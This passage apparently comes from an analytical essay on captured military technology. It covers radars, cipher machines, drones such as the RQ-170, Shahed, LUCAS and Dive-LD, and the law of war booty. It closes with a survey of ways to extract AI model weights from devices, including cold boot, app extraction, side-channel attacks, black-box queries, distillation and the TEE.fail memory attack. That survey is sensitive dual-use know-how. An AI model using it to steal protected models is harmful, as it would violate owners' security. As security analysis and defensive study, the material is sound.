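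Britain responded to Naxos by telling crews to keep H2S off for more of the flight. It also introduced a version with a 3 cm wavelength, mainly for the sharper picture, which Naxos could not detect because the wavelength lay outside its band. In July 1944 Britain captured a German sensor in turn, when a night fighter landed by mistake at Woodbridge in Suffolk. The aircraft carried a receiver that homed on Monica, a small radar in the tails of British bombers that was supposed to warn them of fighters. Some crews had been using Monica for months. After tests confirmed that the receiver could lead fighters to them, Bomber Command removed Monica from its aircraft.

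### An Egyptian radar and a Soviet fighter

The public record has less detail on the next two cases, particularly on what the captors did with their findings. On the night of 26 December 1969, Israeli paratroopers seized a Soviet-made P-12, an early-warning radar with a range of about 200 km, at Ras Ghareb on the Egyptian coast. Helicopters carried it away in two loads. Israel could measure its frequencies, sensitivity and blind spots at leisure, and it shared the find with the United States. Public accounts generally credit the seizure with better jamming, but they omit what the engineers changed and how long it took.

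The captured P-12 gave Israel no reliable way to defeat newer Soviet radars. It had been in service since 1956 and was not the Soviet Union's best. In early 1970 Moscow sent its own air-defence crews to Egypt with newer missiles and radars, chiefly because of Israeli bombing deep inside the country. In the 1973 war the mobile SA-6 missile surprised the Israeli air force, whose jammers were not effective against its guidance radar.

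On 6 September 1976 Viktor Belenko, a Soviet air defence pilot, flew a MiG-25 interceptor to Hakodate in Japan. Western analysts had feared that the MiG-25 was very fast and manoeuvrable. American and Japanese specialists took it apart and found a heavy aircraft built mostly of steel, with vacuum tubes in its electronics. Its radar was powerful enough to overcome a good deal of jamming but poor at detecting low-flying aircraft. Belenko could also tell them about the limits pilots had to observe, which would have been hard to work out from the airframe. Japan returned the aircraft in crates, with some parts missing, about ten weeks after it arrived.

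Much of the American gain was a more accurate picture of the threat. Pilots could plan to come in low, and planners no longer had to prepare for capabilities the aircraft did not have. The Soviet Union had to assume that the radar, the missiles and the system its aircraft used to identify friendly aircraft were all compromised. It changed the identification equipment across its fleet and developed a new version of the MiG-25 with a different radar that could detect low-flying targets. Production began in 1978, and refitting of older aircraft began the following year. This was expensive, but it left the Soviet Union with a better interceptor than the one it had lost. American knowledge of the old radar presumably stayed useful for as long as anyone flew with it.

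### Code machines and replaceable keys

Designers of code machines plan for capture from the start. In 1883 the Dutch-born linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy gets hold of the whole system, so long as the key, which its users can easily change, remains secret. Many Cold War machines used the key to generate a long stream of apparently random bits, which they combined with the message:

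c = p ⊕ G(K)

Here p is the message as a string of ones and zeros, K is the key, G is the machine's process for turning the key into a stream of bits, and c is the encrypted message sent by radio. The symbol ⊕ means that each output bit is 1 if the two input bits differ and 0 if they match. A receiving station with the same machine and key produces the same stream and combines it with c in the same way to recover p.

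Someone who captures a code machine learns its design but still needs the key. A 56-bit key has about 7 × 10¹⁶ possible values, and a computer testing a million a second would need some 2,300 years to try them all. Capture still carries some risk, because taking the machine apart might reveal a flaw that shortens the search. But if the design is sound, the owner can issue new keys and keep using the machine. Radar has no real equivalent to changing the key, since the wavelength of the H2S magnetron was fixed by the shape of its copper block. Model weights are similarly hard to change, because replacing them means retraining. A rival with a captured AI model can also use it to search for inputs that defeat the remaining copies.

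On 23 January 1968 North Korea seized USS Pueblo, an American intelligence ship, in waters that it claimed and the United States regarded as international. The crew had too little time and equipment to destroy everything on board. The machines they lost included a KWR-37, which decoded the continuous broadcast that the US Navy sent to its ships. Its key came from a punched card that operators changed every day. North Korea apparently gave Soviet specialists access to the equipment. The United States replaced the keys and kept using the machines, in line with Kerckhoffs's principle. New keys could not protect messages that a rival had already recorded if the matching old keys were also on board, but they should have protected everything sent afterwards.

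American officials did not know that John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, had begun selling keys to the Soviet Union in 1967. He spied until 1985, later with help from Jerry Whitworth, a serving communications specialist he had recruited. Each new set of keys meant to make the Pueblo's loss harmless could therefore reach Moscow through the spy ring. With both the machine and the keys, Soviet codebreakers did not have to search for the right key. They could decrypt American messages with the machine, or with their own reconstruction of it, much as an American ship would. Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB officer who defected briefly in 1985, told the Americans that Walker's material had let Moscow read more than a million messages.

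Some American officers have suspected that the Soviet Union arranged North Korea's seizure of the Pueblo to get code machines that matched Walker's keys. The timing is suggestive, but there is no good evidence for this, and North Korea had plenty of reasons of its own. It is also unclear how much the captured machines added. Walker had access to technical manuals as well as keys, so Soviet engineers might have been able to rebuild the machines without seeing one. Working examples must at least have saved them time and let them check their reconstructions.

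The United States faced a similar loss on 1 April 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft near the island of Hainan. The EP-3 made an emergency landing at a Chinese airfield with 24 people and a good deal of secret equipment on board. The crew smashed what they could and threw some material into the sea, but they had not been properly trained in emergency destruction and left a lot behind. China returned the aircraft in pieces that July. The United States quickly replaced its cipher keys. As far as is known, investigators worried less about the cipher machines than about files describing which Chinese signals American aircraft could intercept and how well the United States understood them. New keys could not stop China from using that information to change its transmissions or move sensitive traffic to cables.

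## Drones and autonomous vehicles captured since 2011

The crew of the EP-3 smashed at least some of its equipment before the Chinese reached the aircraft. A drone has no crew to do this, so whoever finds one gets whatever survived the landing, unless its designers built in a way to erase or destroy its contents. Since 2011, both Iran and the United States have captured drones and then built recognisably similar ones. The evidence for what they learned is weaker than for the Cold War copies because nearly every technical claim comes from the side that lost the drone or the side that has it.

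### The RQ-170 and its Iranian descendants

In December 2011 Iran announced that it had brought down an RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealthy American reconnaissance drone that the CIA was flying from Afghanistan. An Iranian engineer told an American newspaper that specialists had jammed the drone's control link and then transmitted false GPS signals, so that it landed in Iran while its navigation system placed it at its home base. American officials said it had malfunctioned. Independent engineers later showed that false signals could make a civilian drone miscalculate its position, but military receivers can use encrypted signals that are much harder to fake. Nobody outside the two governments has established which account is correct.

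Iranian television showed an aircraft in surprisingly good condition, although banners hid its underside, where outside analysts suspected damage. President Obama publicly asked for it back. Military Times' *Iran likely to reverse-engineer captured US underwater drone* (2026) recounts that Iran kept it, claimed to have reverse-engineered it and then unveiled aircraft that appeared to draw heavily on its design.

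The resemblance is mostly in the shape. The RQ-170 is a flying wing, with no tail or separate fuselage, and so are the Iranian Shahed-171, which is close to it in appearance, and the much smaller Shahed-191. Anyone with the original can measure its outline. The outline accounts for much of a stealth aircraft's small radar echo, but the rest depends on surface materials, the fit of panels and the way the engine's intake and exhaust are hidden. Small errors there matter less than one might expect. A radar's signal weakens on the way out and again on the way back, so the range R at which a given radar can detect an aircraft grows only with the fourth root of its radar cross-section σ:

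R ∝ σ^(1/4)

Radar can detect a copy with ten times the original's radar cross-section from about 1.8 times as far away, and one with a hundred times the cross-section from about 3.2 times as far. A copy that is less stealthy than the original could therefore still be useful against a mediocre radar.

Nobody has published independent measurements of the Iranian aircraft. The best evidence comes from February 2018, when an Israeli helicopter shot down an Iranian flying-wing drone that had entered Israel from Syria. The Israeli military said that the design derived from the RQ-170 and that it had tracked the drone from launch. Israel had an interest in making these claims and was presumably watching the launch site closely, but the episode gives little reason to think the aircraft can evade good radars.

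Iran apparently did not reproduce the RQ-170's engine. The smaller Iranian versions seem to use either a small jet or a piston engine with a propeller, and they may be small partly because Iran lacked a suitable larger engine. Iran also gave them a different role. The RQ-170 carries cameras and probably a radar, and has no known weapons, while Iran has displayed the smaller versions with light guided missiles. There is no public evidence that Iran copied the American sensors.

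The software is harder to judge from photographs. A flying wing has no tail fin to keep it straight, so a computer usually has to make constant small corrections with the control surfaces. The Iranian aircraft fly, so Iran has software for this, but its engineers could have written it themselves, using the captured airframe as a guide to the aerodynamics. In 2013, Iran broadcast footage that it said came from the drone's memory. If that is true, Iran recovered some stored data, which is much less than recovering and reusing the flight software.

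Some later accounts claim much more. *Israeli Media*, a report by the Israeli channel i24NEWS relayed by the Lebanese broadcaster Al-Manar, credits Iran with a fleet of stealth drones that still serve both Iran and Russia. The White House did release satellite images in 2022 that it said showed a Russian delegation inspecting a Shahed-191, but an inspection is weak evidence of a Russian fleet. Iran demonstrably gained a family of small flying-wing aircraft about three to five years after the capture, which is a useful gain but falls short of reproducing the RQ-170.

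### From the Shahed to LUCAS

The United States has openly copied an Iranian attack drone, the Shahed-136. The drone has triangular wings, a piston engine and a rear propeller, and it flies to coordinates that its operators set before launch and explodes there. Russia began using it against Ukraine in the autumn of 2022, and Ukraine soon had a great deal of wreckage. American officials have said that the US military obtained a damaged Shahed, most likely from Ukraine, and worked with American companies to reverse-engineer it.

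The Arizona company SpektreWorks made the resulting drone, the Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System (LUCAS). It had also made a similar drone, the FLM 136, as a target that imitated the Shahed so that American troops could practise shooting Shaheds down. The same study of the Shahed thus contributed to both a countermeasure and a copy, and the copy required little more than adding a warhead and a way to aim it to the target drone's design.

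In July 2025 the Pentagon displayed LUCAS among a group of new drones that it said had taken 18 months on average to develop. In December 2025 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, announced a LUCAS squadron. The squadron first used the drone in combat at the end of February 2026, in the opening strikes of the American campaign against Iran. Even if the US military received its Shahed in the first weeks of Russian use, less than three and a half years passed between then and LUCAS's first use in combat.

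The Pentagon's 18-month average is close to the roughly 19 months that Tupolev's team took to complete its first copy of the B-29, but copying the B-29 required more than 900 factories and institutes. The Shahed was far easier to copy. Its engine is widely regarded as an Iranian copy of a German design for light aircraft, many of its electronic parts are commercial, and American industry could already make everything in it, usually to a higher standard.

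LUCAS is also only a partial copy of the Shahed. It follows the original's outline and layout but is smaller. SpektreWorks lists a payload of about 18 kg and a range of roughly 700 to 800 km for the FLM 136, while common estimates for the Shahed are at least 40 kg and up to 2,000 km. Photographs of some LUCAS drones show a steerable camera and a satellite terminal, neither of which the original Shahed carried. These could let an operator view a target from far away and change the drone's course, and let several drones exchange information. The additions came from American industry, not from the wreck.

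The weapon is mainly meant to be cheap, at about $35,000 per unit. A cruise missile hits harder and is much more difficult to shoot down, but it can cost a couple of million dollars. Russia's attacks on Ukraine had already shown that slow, cheap drones can be worth launching in large numbers, so that lesson did not depend on capturing a Shahed. The wreck gave American engineers a proven airframe to start from, which probably saved them some months of design and testing, but it is hard to argue that it gave the United States a new ability.

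Iran has since claimed to have recovered LUCAS drones in turn. The claim is plausible, because attack drones regularly crash without exploding, but Iran has offered little evidence that outsiders could use to check what it has or its condition. Iran would learn almost nothing from the airframe, which it designed. The satellite terminal, the camera and any software that recognises targets or coordinates several drones would be new to it, but it has published no findings on these.

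### The Dive-LD

On 8 September 2026 the naval arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guards said it had trapped an American uncrewed submarine at the entrance to the Strait of Hormuz. Sutton (2026), in *Underwater Drone Captured By Iran Matches American Anduril Model*, independently identified the half-submerged vehicle from a photograph. Its flood holes, fastenings, X-shaped rudders and short transparent mast matched those of the Dive-LD, an autonomous underwater vehicle made by the American defence company Anduril. The Dive-LD is 5.8 metres long, weighs about three tons and can map the seabed or hunt for mines for up to ten days without returning to base. Sutton could not tell from the photograph what equipment this one carried.

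Captain Tim Hawkins, a spokesman for Central Command, told Vincent (2026), in *U.S. military’s Anduril Dive-LD drone was ‘dead in the water’*, that the drone had malfunctioned and drifted for more than a day before Iran announced the capture. He said the drone, an older model, had been surveying regional waters, had collected no sensitive data, and carried no classified sonar or radar. *Iran says it captured US submarine drone in Strait of Hormuz* (Ali and Brock, 2026) reported that Reuters could not verify the Iranian account and that the Pentagon did not address it.

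Both sides agree that Iran has the vehicle, but they disagree on whether Iran did more than pick it up. On 6 September the Guards had announced an attack on an American unmanned submarine trying to enter the strait. Binnie, in *Anduril confirms Iran captured UUV*, points out that they did not connect this attack with the capture two days later. The close dates raise the possibility of a link, but if the Guards had disabled the vehicle themselves, they would have had every reason to publicize it.

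Trevithick (2026), in *Everything We Know About The U.S. Navy's Submersible Drone Iran Just Captured*, infers that American forces had completely lost track of the vehicle, since they did not destroy it before or while Iran was recovering it. That seems likely, but they might instead have known roughly where it was and decided it wasn't worth risking a ship or an aircraft. Nobody has said publicly what attempts they made to get it back.

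#### What was on board

Hawkins's assurance about sensitive data leaves room for a good deal of ordinary data. A vehicle that surveys the sea has to store what it finds until it can surface or return, because radio waves hardly penetrate seawater. The depth at which a signal falls to about 37 per cent of its strength is roughly

δ ≈ 250 / √f metres

where f is the frequency in cycles per second. At one million cycles per second, around the middle of the AM radio band, δ is 25 centimetres. Sound travels much further under water but carries little information.

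PressTV's *Prize catch beneath the waves* (2026) lists navigation data and seabed intelligence among what the capture could expose. PressTV is an Iranian state broadcaster, and it presents this exposure only as a possibility. Iran already has its own charts of the strait, so it would be more interested in a record of where the vehicle had been, since that might show which routes the US Navy was checking for mines.

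The same physics means that the vehicle must carry the software that steers it. White's point that a captured platform may hold only a fraction of an AI system's capability applies to drones with a good connection to a server, but much less to a vehicle that spends days out of contact and has to avoid obstacles, follow a survey plan and deal with faults on its own. Anduril has not said how much of this software uses trained models, but whatever software the vehicle used under water was probably on board when Iran found it.

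The software may be hard to access. Bryan Clark, a naval analyst at the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Military Times that Iranian engineers "could definitely reverse-engineer the mechanical systems", but that the software has built-in defences, which he did not describe. According to Al-Manar's relay, the Pentagon made the more specific claim that encryption keys and software are wiped automatically, but Hawkins's statements to American reporters do not include this claim. By the same account, the vehicle's computer had suddenly shut down during the mission, so a wipe that needed a working computer might not have run. The Israeli channel also said that the vehicle had no self-destruct charge because of American safety rules that protect sailors and other vessels.

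#### How useful the mechanics would be

Clark's judgement on the mechanical parts is easier to check against how such vehicles work. Anduril gives the Dive-LD a maximum depth of 6,000 metres, where the water pressure is

p = ρgh ≈ 1,025 × 9.81 × 6,000 ≈ 60 million pascals

or about 600 atmospheres. Here ρ is the density of seawater, g the acceleration due to gravity and h the depth. The flood holes let water into the outer hull, so the hull does not have to resist this pressure. Only sealed parts inside, such as the housings for electronics, do. Iranian engineers can measure the housings and seals and see how Anduril solved the problem. But most of the Persian Gulf is less than 100 metres deep, so Iran has little use there for a vehicle that can reach 6,000.

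Long endurance and accurate navigation would help the captor more. An underwater vehicle cannot receive GPS, so it typically estimates its position from gyroscopes and a sonar that measures its speed over the seabed. If the error is 0.1 per cent of the distance travelled, a vehicle moving at two knots for ten days without surfacing covers about 890 km and ends up nearly a kilometre from where it should be. With instruments ten times worse, the error would be about nine kilometres, enough to miss a shipping lane. A captor can see which instruments the vehicle uses, but it still has to buy them or learn to make them to the same precision.

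Iran has built several kinds of armed underwater drone and supplied at least two of them to the Houthi movement in Yemen. Sutton considers the Dive-LD significantly more sophisticated than any of these drones. Farzin Nadimi of the Washington Institute for Near East Policy told Military Times that the capture could help the Guards improve their own designs. This seems more realistic than Iran reproducing the Dive-LD, because a better seal or rudder arrangement can be added to an existing vehicle without copying the rest.

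Iran could also pass the vehicle to Russia or China. Trevithick notes that the Chinese navy has very active programmes for uncrewed underwater vehicles. China has the industry to make most of the parts, so it might gain less from copying the mechanics than from learning how noisy the vehicle is and how its sensors perform, which would help it detect others. The drone's age is only partly reassuring, because the Dive-LD was the testbed for Ghost Shark, the larger underwater drone that Anduril developed for Australia, and some of what an examiner learns from the older vehicle may apply to the newer one.

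#### Planning to lose some

Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, responded to the capture by calling the Dive-LD a "mass-produced attritable submarine". Attritable means cheap enough that the owner expects to lose some in use. In the post, which Binnie quotes, Luckey said the vehicle had operated for thousands of hours over several months before its capture, and that Anduril had designed it for places where it expected that the vehicle might be captured. His account is slightly at odds with the Navy's description of a defective older model, though a vehicle can work well for months and then fail, and each party had a reputation to protect.

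A Dive-LD costs about $2.5 million, as much as about 70 LUCAS drones, so "attritable" covers a wide range of prices. Whether a vehicle is attritable depends on its price relative to the value of its work and the cost of the alternatives. A crewed submarine, for example, costs billions of dollars and carries more than a hundred people.

The usual argument for attritable systems counts the replacement cost of each loss. The cost of leakage behaves differently, because a rival learns most of what it can from the first intact example and much less from the second. If p is the chance of losing a vehicle to a rival on any one mission, the chance of at least one capture in n missions is

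1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at one per cent, this probability is 63 per cent after 100 missions and 95 per cent after 300. The one per cent is only an illustration, but Anduril announced in 2024 that a new factory would raise its capacity from 12 Dive-LDs a year to 200, and a fleet on that scale would complete hundreds of missions quickly. An owner who plans to use these vehicles in contested waters should assume from the start that a rival will examine one. The owner can keep its best sensors off them, as the Navy says it did here, and plan to change the software after a capture.

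Iran does not appear to have published any technical findings from the Dive-LD since its capture. On 27 September the Guards claimed to have captured a second vehicle, a REMUS 600, an older and smaller American underwater vehicle. They said they had used intelligence and electronic warfare to capture it and that Iranian specialists were examining it to recover its data, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says it seized US underwater vehicle, state media reports* (2026). These claims rest on the Guards' word, and the Guards have not yet reported recovering any data.

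### What a teardown of the V2U showed

Ukraine's military intelligence has published more detail about a captured system's electronics than Iran has. In June 2025 it described the V2U, a Russian attack drone that it said could find and choose targets on its own. The drone carried a camera, a satellite navigation receiver and a Chinese-made computer containing an Nvidia Jetson Orin, the same family of module that Ukrainian specialists later found in the Molniya. Investigators found no conventional radio link for a pilot to fly it, although it had the mobile-phone modem that Militarnyi described.

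These parts included a computer far more powerful than an autopilot needs. The drone had no conventional control link, so it had to do at least some of its navigation itself. The Ukrainian investigators concluded that it compared the camera's view with stored images of the terrain. If so, jamming its satellite navigation would be less effective than against a simpler drone.

The computer sets only a loose limit on how capable the model is. Jetson Orin modules have peak ratings between about 20 and 275 trillion operations a second. A small recognition model might need 10 billion operations to process one image, and a fairly large one 100 billion. At 30 images a second, these require

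10 × 10⁹ × 30 = 0.3 trillion operations a second

100 × 10⁹ × 30 = 3 trillion operations a second

Programs reach only part of a module's peak rating in practice, but a crude model and a good one would both fit on even the weakest module. An investigator therefore cannot tell them apart by identifying the module.

The parts also don't show how autonomous the drone was. The modem might have sent video to an operator who approved each target, or it might only have reported the drone's position. Mobile coverage near the front is patchy, so the degree of autonomy could vary between flights. Investigators need the software to learn what the drone would attack, and they need to run it on many images to learn how often it would be wrong. Ukraine has not published such results for the V2U. Investigators did read the list of object types the Molniya was meant to target, but that list doesn't give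 the error rate.

No public source confirms that any state has recovered a trained model from a captured weapon and used it. The Molniya comes closest, and Ukraine may well have copied its unencrypted weights for study. If Ukraine has also reused them, it would have good reason to keep that secret, because Russia would start encrypting its drones if it found out. Another possible reason for the lack of known cases is that a small recognition model is not worth the trouble of adapting. Their absence is weak evidence of what a state would do with a captured model that it could not train for itself.

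### What a captor may lawfully do

During a war, a state that captures enemy military equipment may generally keep it, use it and take it apart. Article 53 of the Hague Regulations of 1907 lets an occupying army seize movable property of the enemy state that can support military operations. An older customary rule makes equipment taken on the battlefield the property of the captor's state. In an article for the Lieber Institute, White describes a scholarly dispute over whether "war booty" survives as a separate doctrine or is just an application of military necessity, but he finds the right to capture fairly well settled either way. He sees little reason to treat the software in a lawfully captured drone differently from the hardware. On that view, a captor may extract and analyse a drone's AI model just as it may dismantle a radar.

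The Iranian cases occurred in both peace and war. In 2011 the United States and Iran were not at war, so Iran could not claim the RQ-170 as booty and relied instead on the drone's unauthorised entry into its airspace. In 2022 Iranian forces tried to tow away one American Saildrone, an uncrewed surface vessel, and briefly took two more, again without a war to justify it. By September 2026 the two countries were fighting, and on an ordinary reading of the law the Dive-LD became Iranian property when the Guards recovered it.

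Booty covers the enemy state's property, but a military AI system may also use property that the state does not own. Under Article 53 of the 1907 Hague Regulations, an occupying army may seize privately owned communications equipment and munitions, but must return them and settle compensation once peace is made. This rule might cover a company's servers even if an army was renting them. The drafters did not have to consider what returning something means when the captor has kept a perfect copy, and the answer is not clear from the text.

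International law also limits how a captor can use captured weapons in combat. Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions, forbids using enemy flags, insignia and uniforms during attacks, so a captured drone needs new markings before the captor attacks with it. Article 36 of the same treaty requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. White asks whether a captured model that the captor has substantially retrained counts as a new weapon and so needs a fresh review.

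It seems to me fairly clear that the first use of a captured model requires a review. "Acquires" is a broad word, and a weapon is usually considered new if it is new to the state acquiring it. A Ukrainian unit that wanted to field a captured Russian targeting model would therefore need a review even if it changed nothing. It is harder to say when later retraining requires another. Few lawyers would demand a full review each time engineers add a week's footage, but a model retrained to recognise people instead of vehicles, or moved from a surveillance drone to an armed one, raises different legal questions from the version that passed. The treaty sets no threshold between these cases.

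Russia and Ukraine are parties to the Protocol, while the United States and Iran have signed but not ratified it. The United States reviews new weapons under its own policy, and its directive on autonomous weapons also requires further testing after changes to a system. In practice, review is difficult for any captor because the original owner's test records and legal assessment do not come with the drone. White thinks that assessment would be little help anyway once the model has learned from different data. Before using the Molniya's model, for example, Ukraine would have to remove propane tanks from the target list, then use its own images to find out what else the model mistakes for a military target.

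## Experiments on recovering a model from a device

Ukrainian investigators could read the files on the captured Molniya because Russia had not encrypted them. Encryption would have made their work harder, but a drone needs its model's weights in readable form while it flies, and most experiments on recovering models exploit this.

### Storage, memory and processor

A device holds its model in up to three places. Permanent storage, usually a flash chip, keeps the model file when the power is off. At start-up the device copies the weights into working memory, which is faster but loses its contents without power. The processor then fetches a few weights at a time and multiplies them by parts of the input.

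Encryption works best on permanent storage. Nobody can find a 256-bit key by trial and error, so the encrypted file alone is useless to a captor. But a device that starts without its owner's help needs access to the key, which designers usually store in the processor chip, and specialists can sometimes extract it. In 2010 the American engineer Christopher Tarnovsky announced that he had read secrets out of a widely used security chip after months of work with laboratory equipment.

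Some processors also encrypt working memory, but they still decrypt the weights before computing with them. Methods for computing directly on encrypted numbers are far too slow for a drone that must process 30 images a second. A device can therefore keep everything encrypted under one key while it is switched off, but when running it usually has the whole model in memory, and some of the model is always unencrypted.

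Cutting the power to a device doesn't clear its memory instantly. In 2021 researchers used this delay in a "cold boot" attack on Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2, a plug-in chip for running AI models. They recovered the model's weights but not the type of each layer, according to a comparison of attacks in *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025). Reading the weights from memory in bulk is faster than recovering them one by one, as the methods described below do.

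### Models in phone apps

Phone apps are an easy target because an attacker can install them on a phone he fully controls. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020) analysed 46,753 Android apps from Chinese and American stores. According to *NeuroDeX* (2025), 41 per cent of the apps that used machine learning did not protect their models, and Sun and colleagues, who ran the 2020 study, could extract models from 66 per cent of those that did. Models could therefore be obtained from about 80 per cent of the apps that used machine learning (0.41 + 0.59 × 0.66 ≈ 0.80).

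The review *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) describes a newer study that covered more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted 16,500 models. Searching the app packages worked for 49 per cent of all models, or 34 per cent if each distinct model counts once. Sun's team counted apps and the newer study counted models, so the lower figures don't show that protection has improved. *NeuroDeX* reports that DeMistify, an automated tool, could run 83 per cent of extracted models.

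Encryption alone does little to protect a model in a phone app. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025), a study of a Google service that checks images on Android phones, explains that someone with full control of a running phone can intercept a model as the app loads it, after decryption. The researchers found SafetyCore's model by examining the files, so they did not need to intercept it.

A weapon's designers can secure its software much more tightly than an app developer can. They must also guard against ordinary programming mistakes, which would give a captor a much easier way in than any of the laboratory methods below.

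### Weights from a side channel

If the software is locked and the memory is out of reach, a captor can still measure the processor while it works. A side channel is a physical trace of computation, such as power use or electromagnetic emission, that reveals what a device is processing. The trace varies slightly with the number of bits that switch between 0 and 1. A recognition model mostly adds up long sums, one product at a time:

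s(j) = s(j−1) + w(j) · x(j)

Here x(j) is a number from the input, w(j) is a weight and s(j) is the running total. An attacker who supplies the image and has already recovered the earlier weights knows everything on the right except w(j). He can calculate how many bits each possible value of w(j) would switch, then see which prediction best matches the measurements over many runs. A 16-bit weight has at most 65,536 possible values, so a computer can try them all. But the signal is faint, and a model has many weights.

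Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, used this approach on two Nvidia boards, the Jetson Nano and the newer Jetson Orin Nano, which is from the same family as the module in the V2U. They targeted a version of EfficientNet-B0, a standard image recogniser with about five million weights. They recovered 9,564 parameters from the first two layers on the Jetson Nano after ten days of measuring, and 316 from the first layer on the Orin Nano after one day.

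Each weight then took five or six minutes of computing. Five million weights at six minutes each would take one machine about 57 years, or 1,000 machines three weeks. The BarraCUDA team considered a full extraction beyond its own means but within those of a well-funded company or state.

This now looks optimistic. The weights in the BarraCUDA experiments were random numbers, and trained networks are harder to attack. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, a study with three of the same authors, simulated an attacker whose instruments picked up no noise at all. They counted how many runs of the model the attacker would have to measure to build a copy as accurate as the original:

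| Network | Layers | Weights | Runs measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image recogniser | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | 200,000 were not enough |

The last two networks are almost the same size, so the difficulty comes mainly from depth. A recogniser reduces a picture to a label, and each layer discards some detail on the way. Deep in the network many of the numbers entering a calculation are zero or hardly change from one picture to the next. A weight that always multiplies zero leaves nothing to measure. (It also has no effect on the answer, which is one reason why an inexact copy can work well.)

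Rounding also makes weights harder to recover. A 16-bit floating-point number between 8 and 16 can change only in steps of 1/128, or about 0.0078. If the running total is 8 and the next product is 0.003, the processor rounds the sum back to 8. A product of 0.002 or 0.001 would give the same result, so the attacker cannot tell which weight was used.

Real measurements also contain noise. Qaiss and colleagues found that, with a realistic amount of it, recovering the first layer alone took more than ten million runs. To their knowledge, nobody has recovered every layer of a realistic trained model from an edge device, which runs the model locally instead of in a data centre. They evidently mean through side-channel attacks, since people routinely extract whole models from phones.

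The attacks started out inefficient but are improving. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) attacked the Orin Nano's Tensor Cores, the specialised circuits that run most large models, and combined signals from several calculations that share a weight. The test network had only two layers. The team also detected traces of a language model's weights from a metre away, through glass, while the model ran on a desktop graphics card. That test took two million measurements and assumed that the attacker already knew seven neighbouring weights, and the team did not consider it practical yet. *Guess My Weight* (2026) describes another attack, which recovers a single 32-bit weight.

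*Kraken* also describes a shortcut that could matter for military systems. Many developers use a method called LoRA to train only a small addition to an open-weight model. Instead of training a full table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, they might train two tables of 1,000 by 8, which hold 16,000 numbers rather than a million. A captor who recognised the open model could download it and would have to recover only the addition. This would greatly reduce the work, but nobody appears to have demonstrated it on a complete model.

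### TPUXtract and the structure of a model

BarraCUDA assumed that the attacker already knew the network's structure, such as the number, type and size of its layers. TPUXtract recovers this structure from Google's Edge TPU, a small chip for running models in cameras and similar devices. Its reported accuracy of 99.91 per cent applies only to the structural settings. Kurian and colleagues state that the attack does not extract weights, although press accounts described it as copying the whole model.

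The team ran candidate layers on the chip and compared their electromagnetic signals with the target's, one layer at a time. Each layer had 5,530 possible configurations and took about three hours. The 18 models they tested had between 28 and 242 layers, so a full reading would take from three and a half days to a month. The mistakes were minor. In one network with 308 settings, the attack got only one wrong, giving 963 nodes instead of 965.

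A captor who recovers a model's structure but not its weights has an untrained model. This is of fairly little use because so many recognisers use published designs. The structure would be more useful if the design were unusual, or if the captor were preparing to extract the weights.

### A laboratory board and a damaged drone

Both the BarraCUDA and TPUXtract teams had working boards that they could open, power and run for as long as they liked. The BarraCUDA team also used identical hardware to learn where the signal appeared, and had to know the model's inputs or, for the Orin Nano, choose them. TPUXtract requires the attacker to load his own models onto the target chip.

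A state that recovered an intact Molniya could probably reproduce most of these conditions. The computing module is sold commercially, so the captor could practise on a spare, and its engineers could feed in chosen images through the camera cable. If every Molniya in a batch carries the same weights, the captor needs only one with a working processor. Recovering a model from a purpose-built military chip would be harder, because the captor might not have a spare to practise on.

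A badly damaged drone could be much less useful to its captor, depending on what broke. If the processor is dead but the flash chip survived, a technician can read the chip on another board and, if the model file is unencrypted, recover the whole model. If the file is encrypted and the key was in the dead processor, the file is probably useless unless specialists can still extract the key. A side-channel attack is impossible because the dead processor can't run the model.

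The National Academies committee judged in 2023 that attacks requiring unimpeded access to a model were unlikely to be practical against deployed US Air Force systems, given the usual protections. That seems reasonable for a system still under American control, but capture removes some of those protections, such as guards and network controls, and gives the captor months to try to defeat the rest.

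### Questions put to a sealed device

Suppose the captor can run the device but can't get at its memory or measure its processor. He has black-box access, meaning that he can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access would give him the weights and structure as well. For some networks, black-box access is enough to calculate the weights. The idea is easiest to see with a network that has one neuron:

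f(x) = a · max(0, w · x + b)

where x is the list of input numbers, w the list of weights, and a and b are constants. The output stays at zero until w · x + b becomes positive, then rises in a straight line. An attacker who finds the bend can measure how steeply the output rises as each input changes. The ratios between these slopes are the ratios between the weights. Larger networks of this type have many bends, which mathematicians can untangle layer by layer.

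Qaiss and colleagues explain that published attacks of this kind work on small or simple networks, usually ones that use 64-bit numbers. They judged the attacks inapplicable to their own larger 16-bit networks. The coarser rounding of 16-bit numbers makes the bends harder to locate.

A company that offers a model over the internet can add noise to the answers or limit the number of questions. A captor usually faces no such limit, and a device that handles 30 images a second can process about 2.6 million a day. The simplest attacks need the model's exact numerical output, but a weapon might reveal only which way it steers. The captor could instead train a new model on the answers (distillation), which requires neither the original weights nor the bends.

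### TEE.fail and protected memory

Servers often run sensitive work inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area whose memory the processor encrypts. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, a physical attack on TEEs in recent Intel and AMD servers. They placed a device between the processor and its memory to record the traffic. The equipment cost under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025).

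The weakness lay in how the processors encrypt memory. If the same data at the same place always produce the same encrypted result, an observer can gradually build a dictionary that matches encrypted results to the original data. Intel (2025) describes the attack this way and notes that it extends the same group's earlier work on an older type of memory.

The researchers used it to extract cryptographic keys, including the ones a server uses to prove to a distant owner that its TEE is genuine. SecurityWeek reports that an attacker with those keys can also get around Nvidia's protection for AI work on its graphics chips. An owner might then send weights to an unsafe server that appears safe. The published accounts describe stolen keys and false proofs of safety, but do not report the theft of a model.

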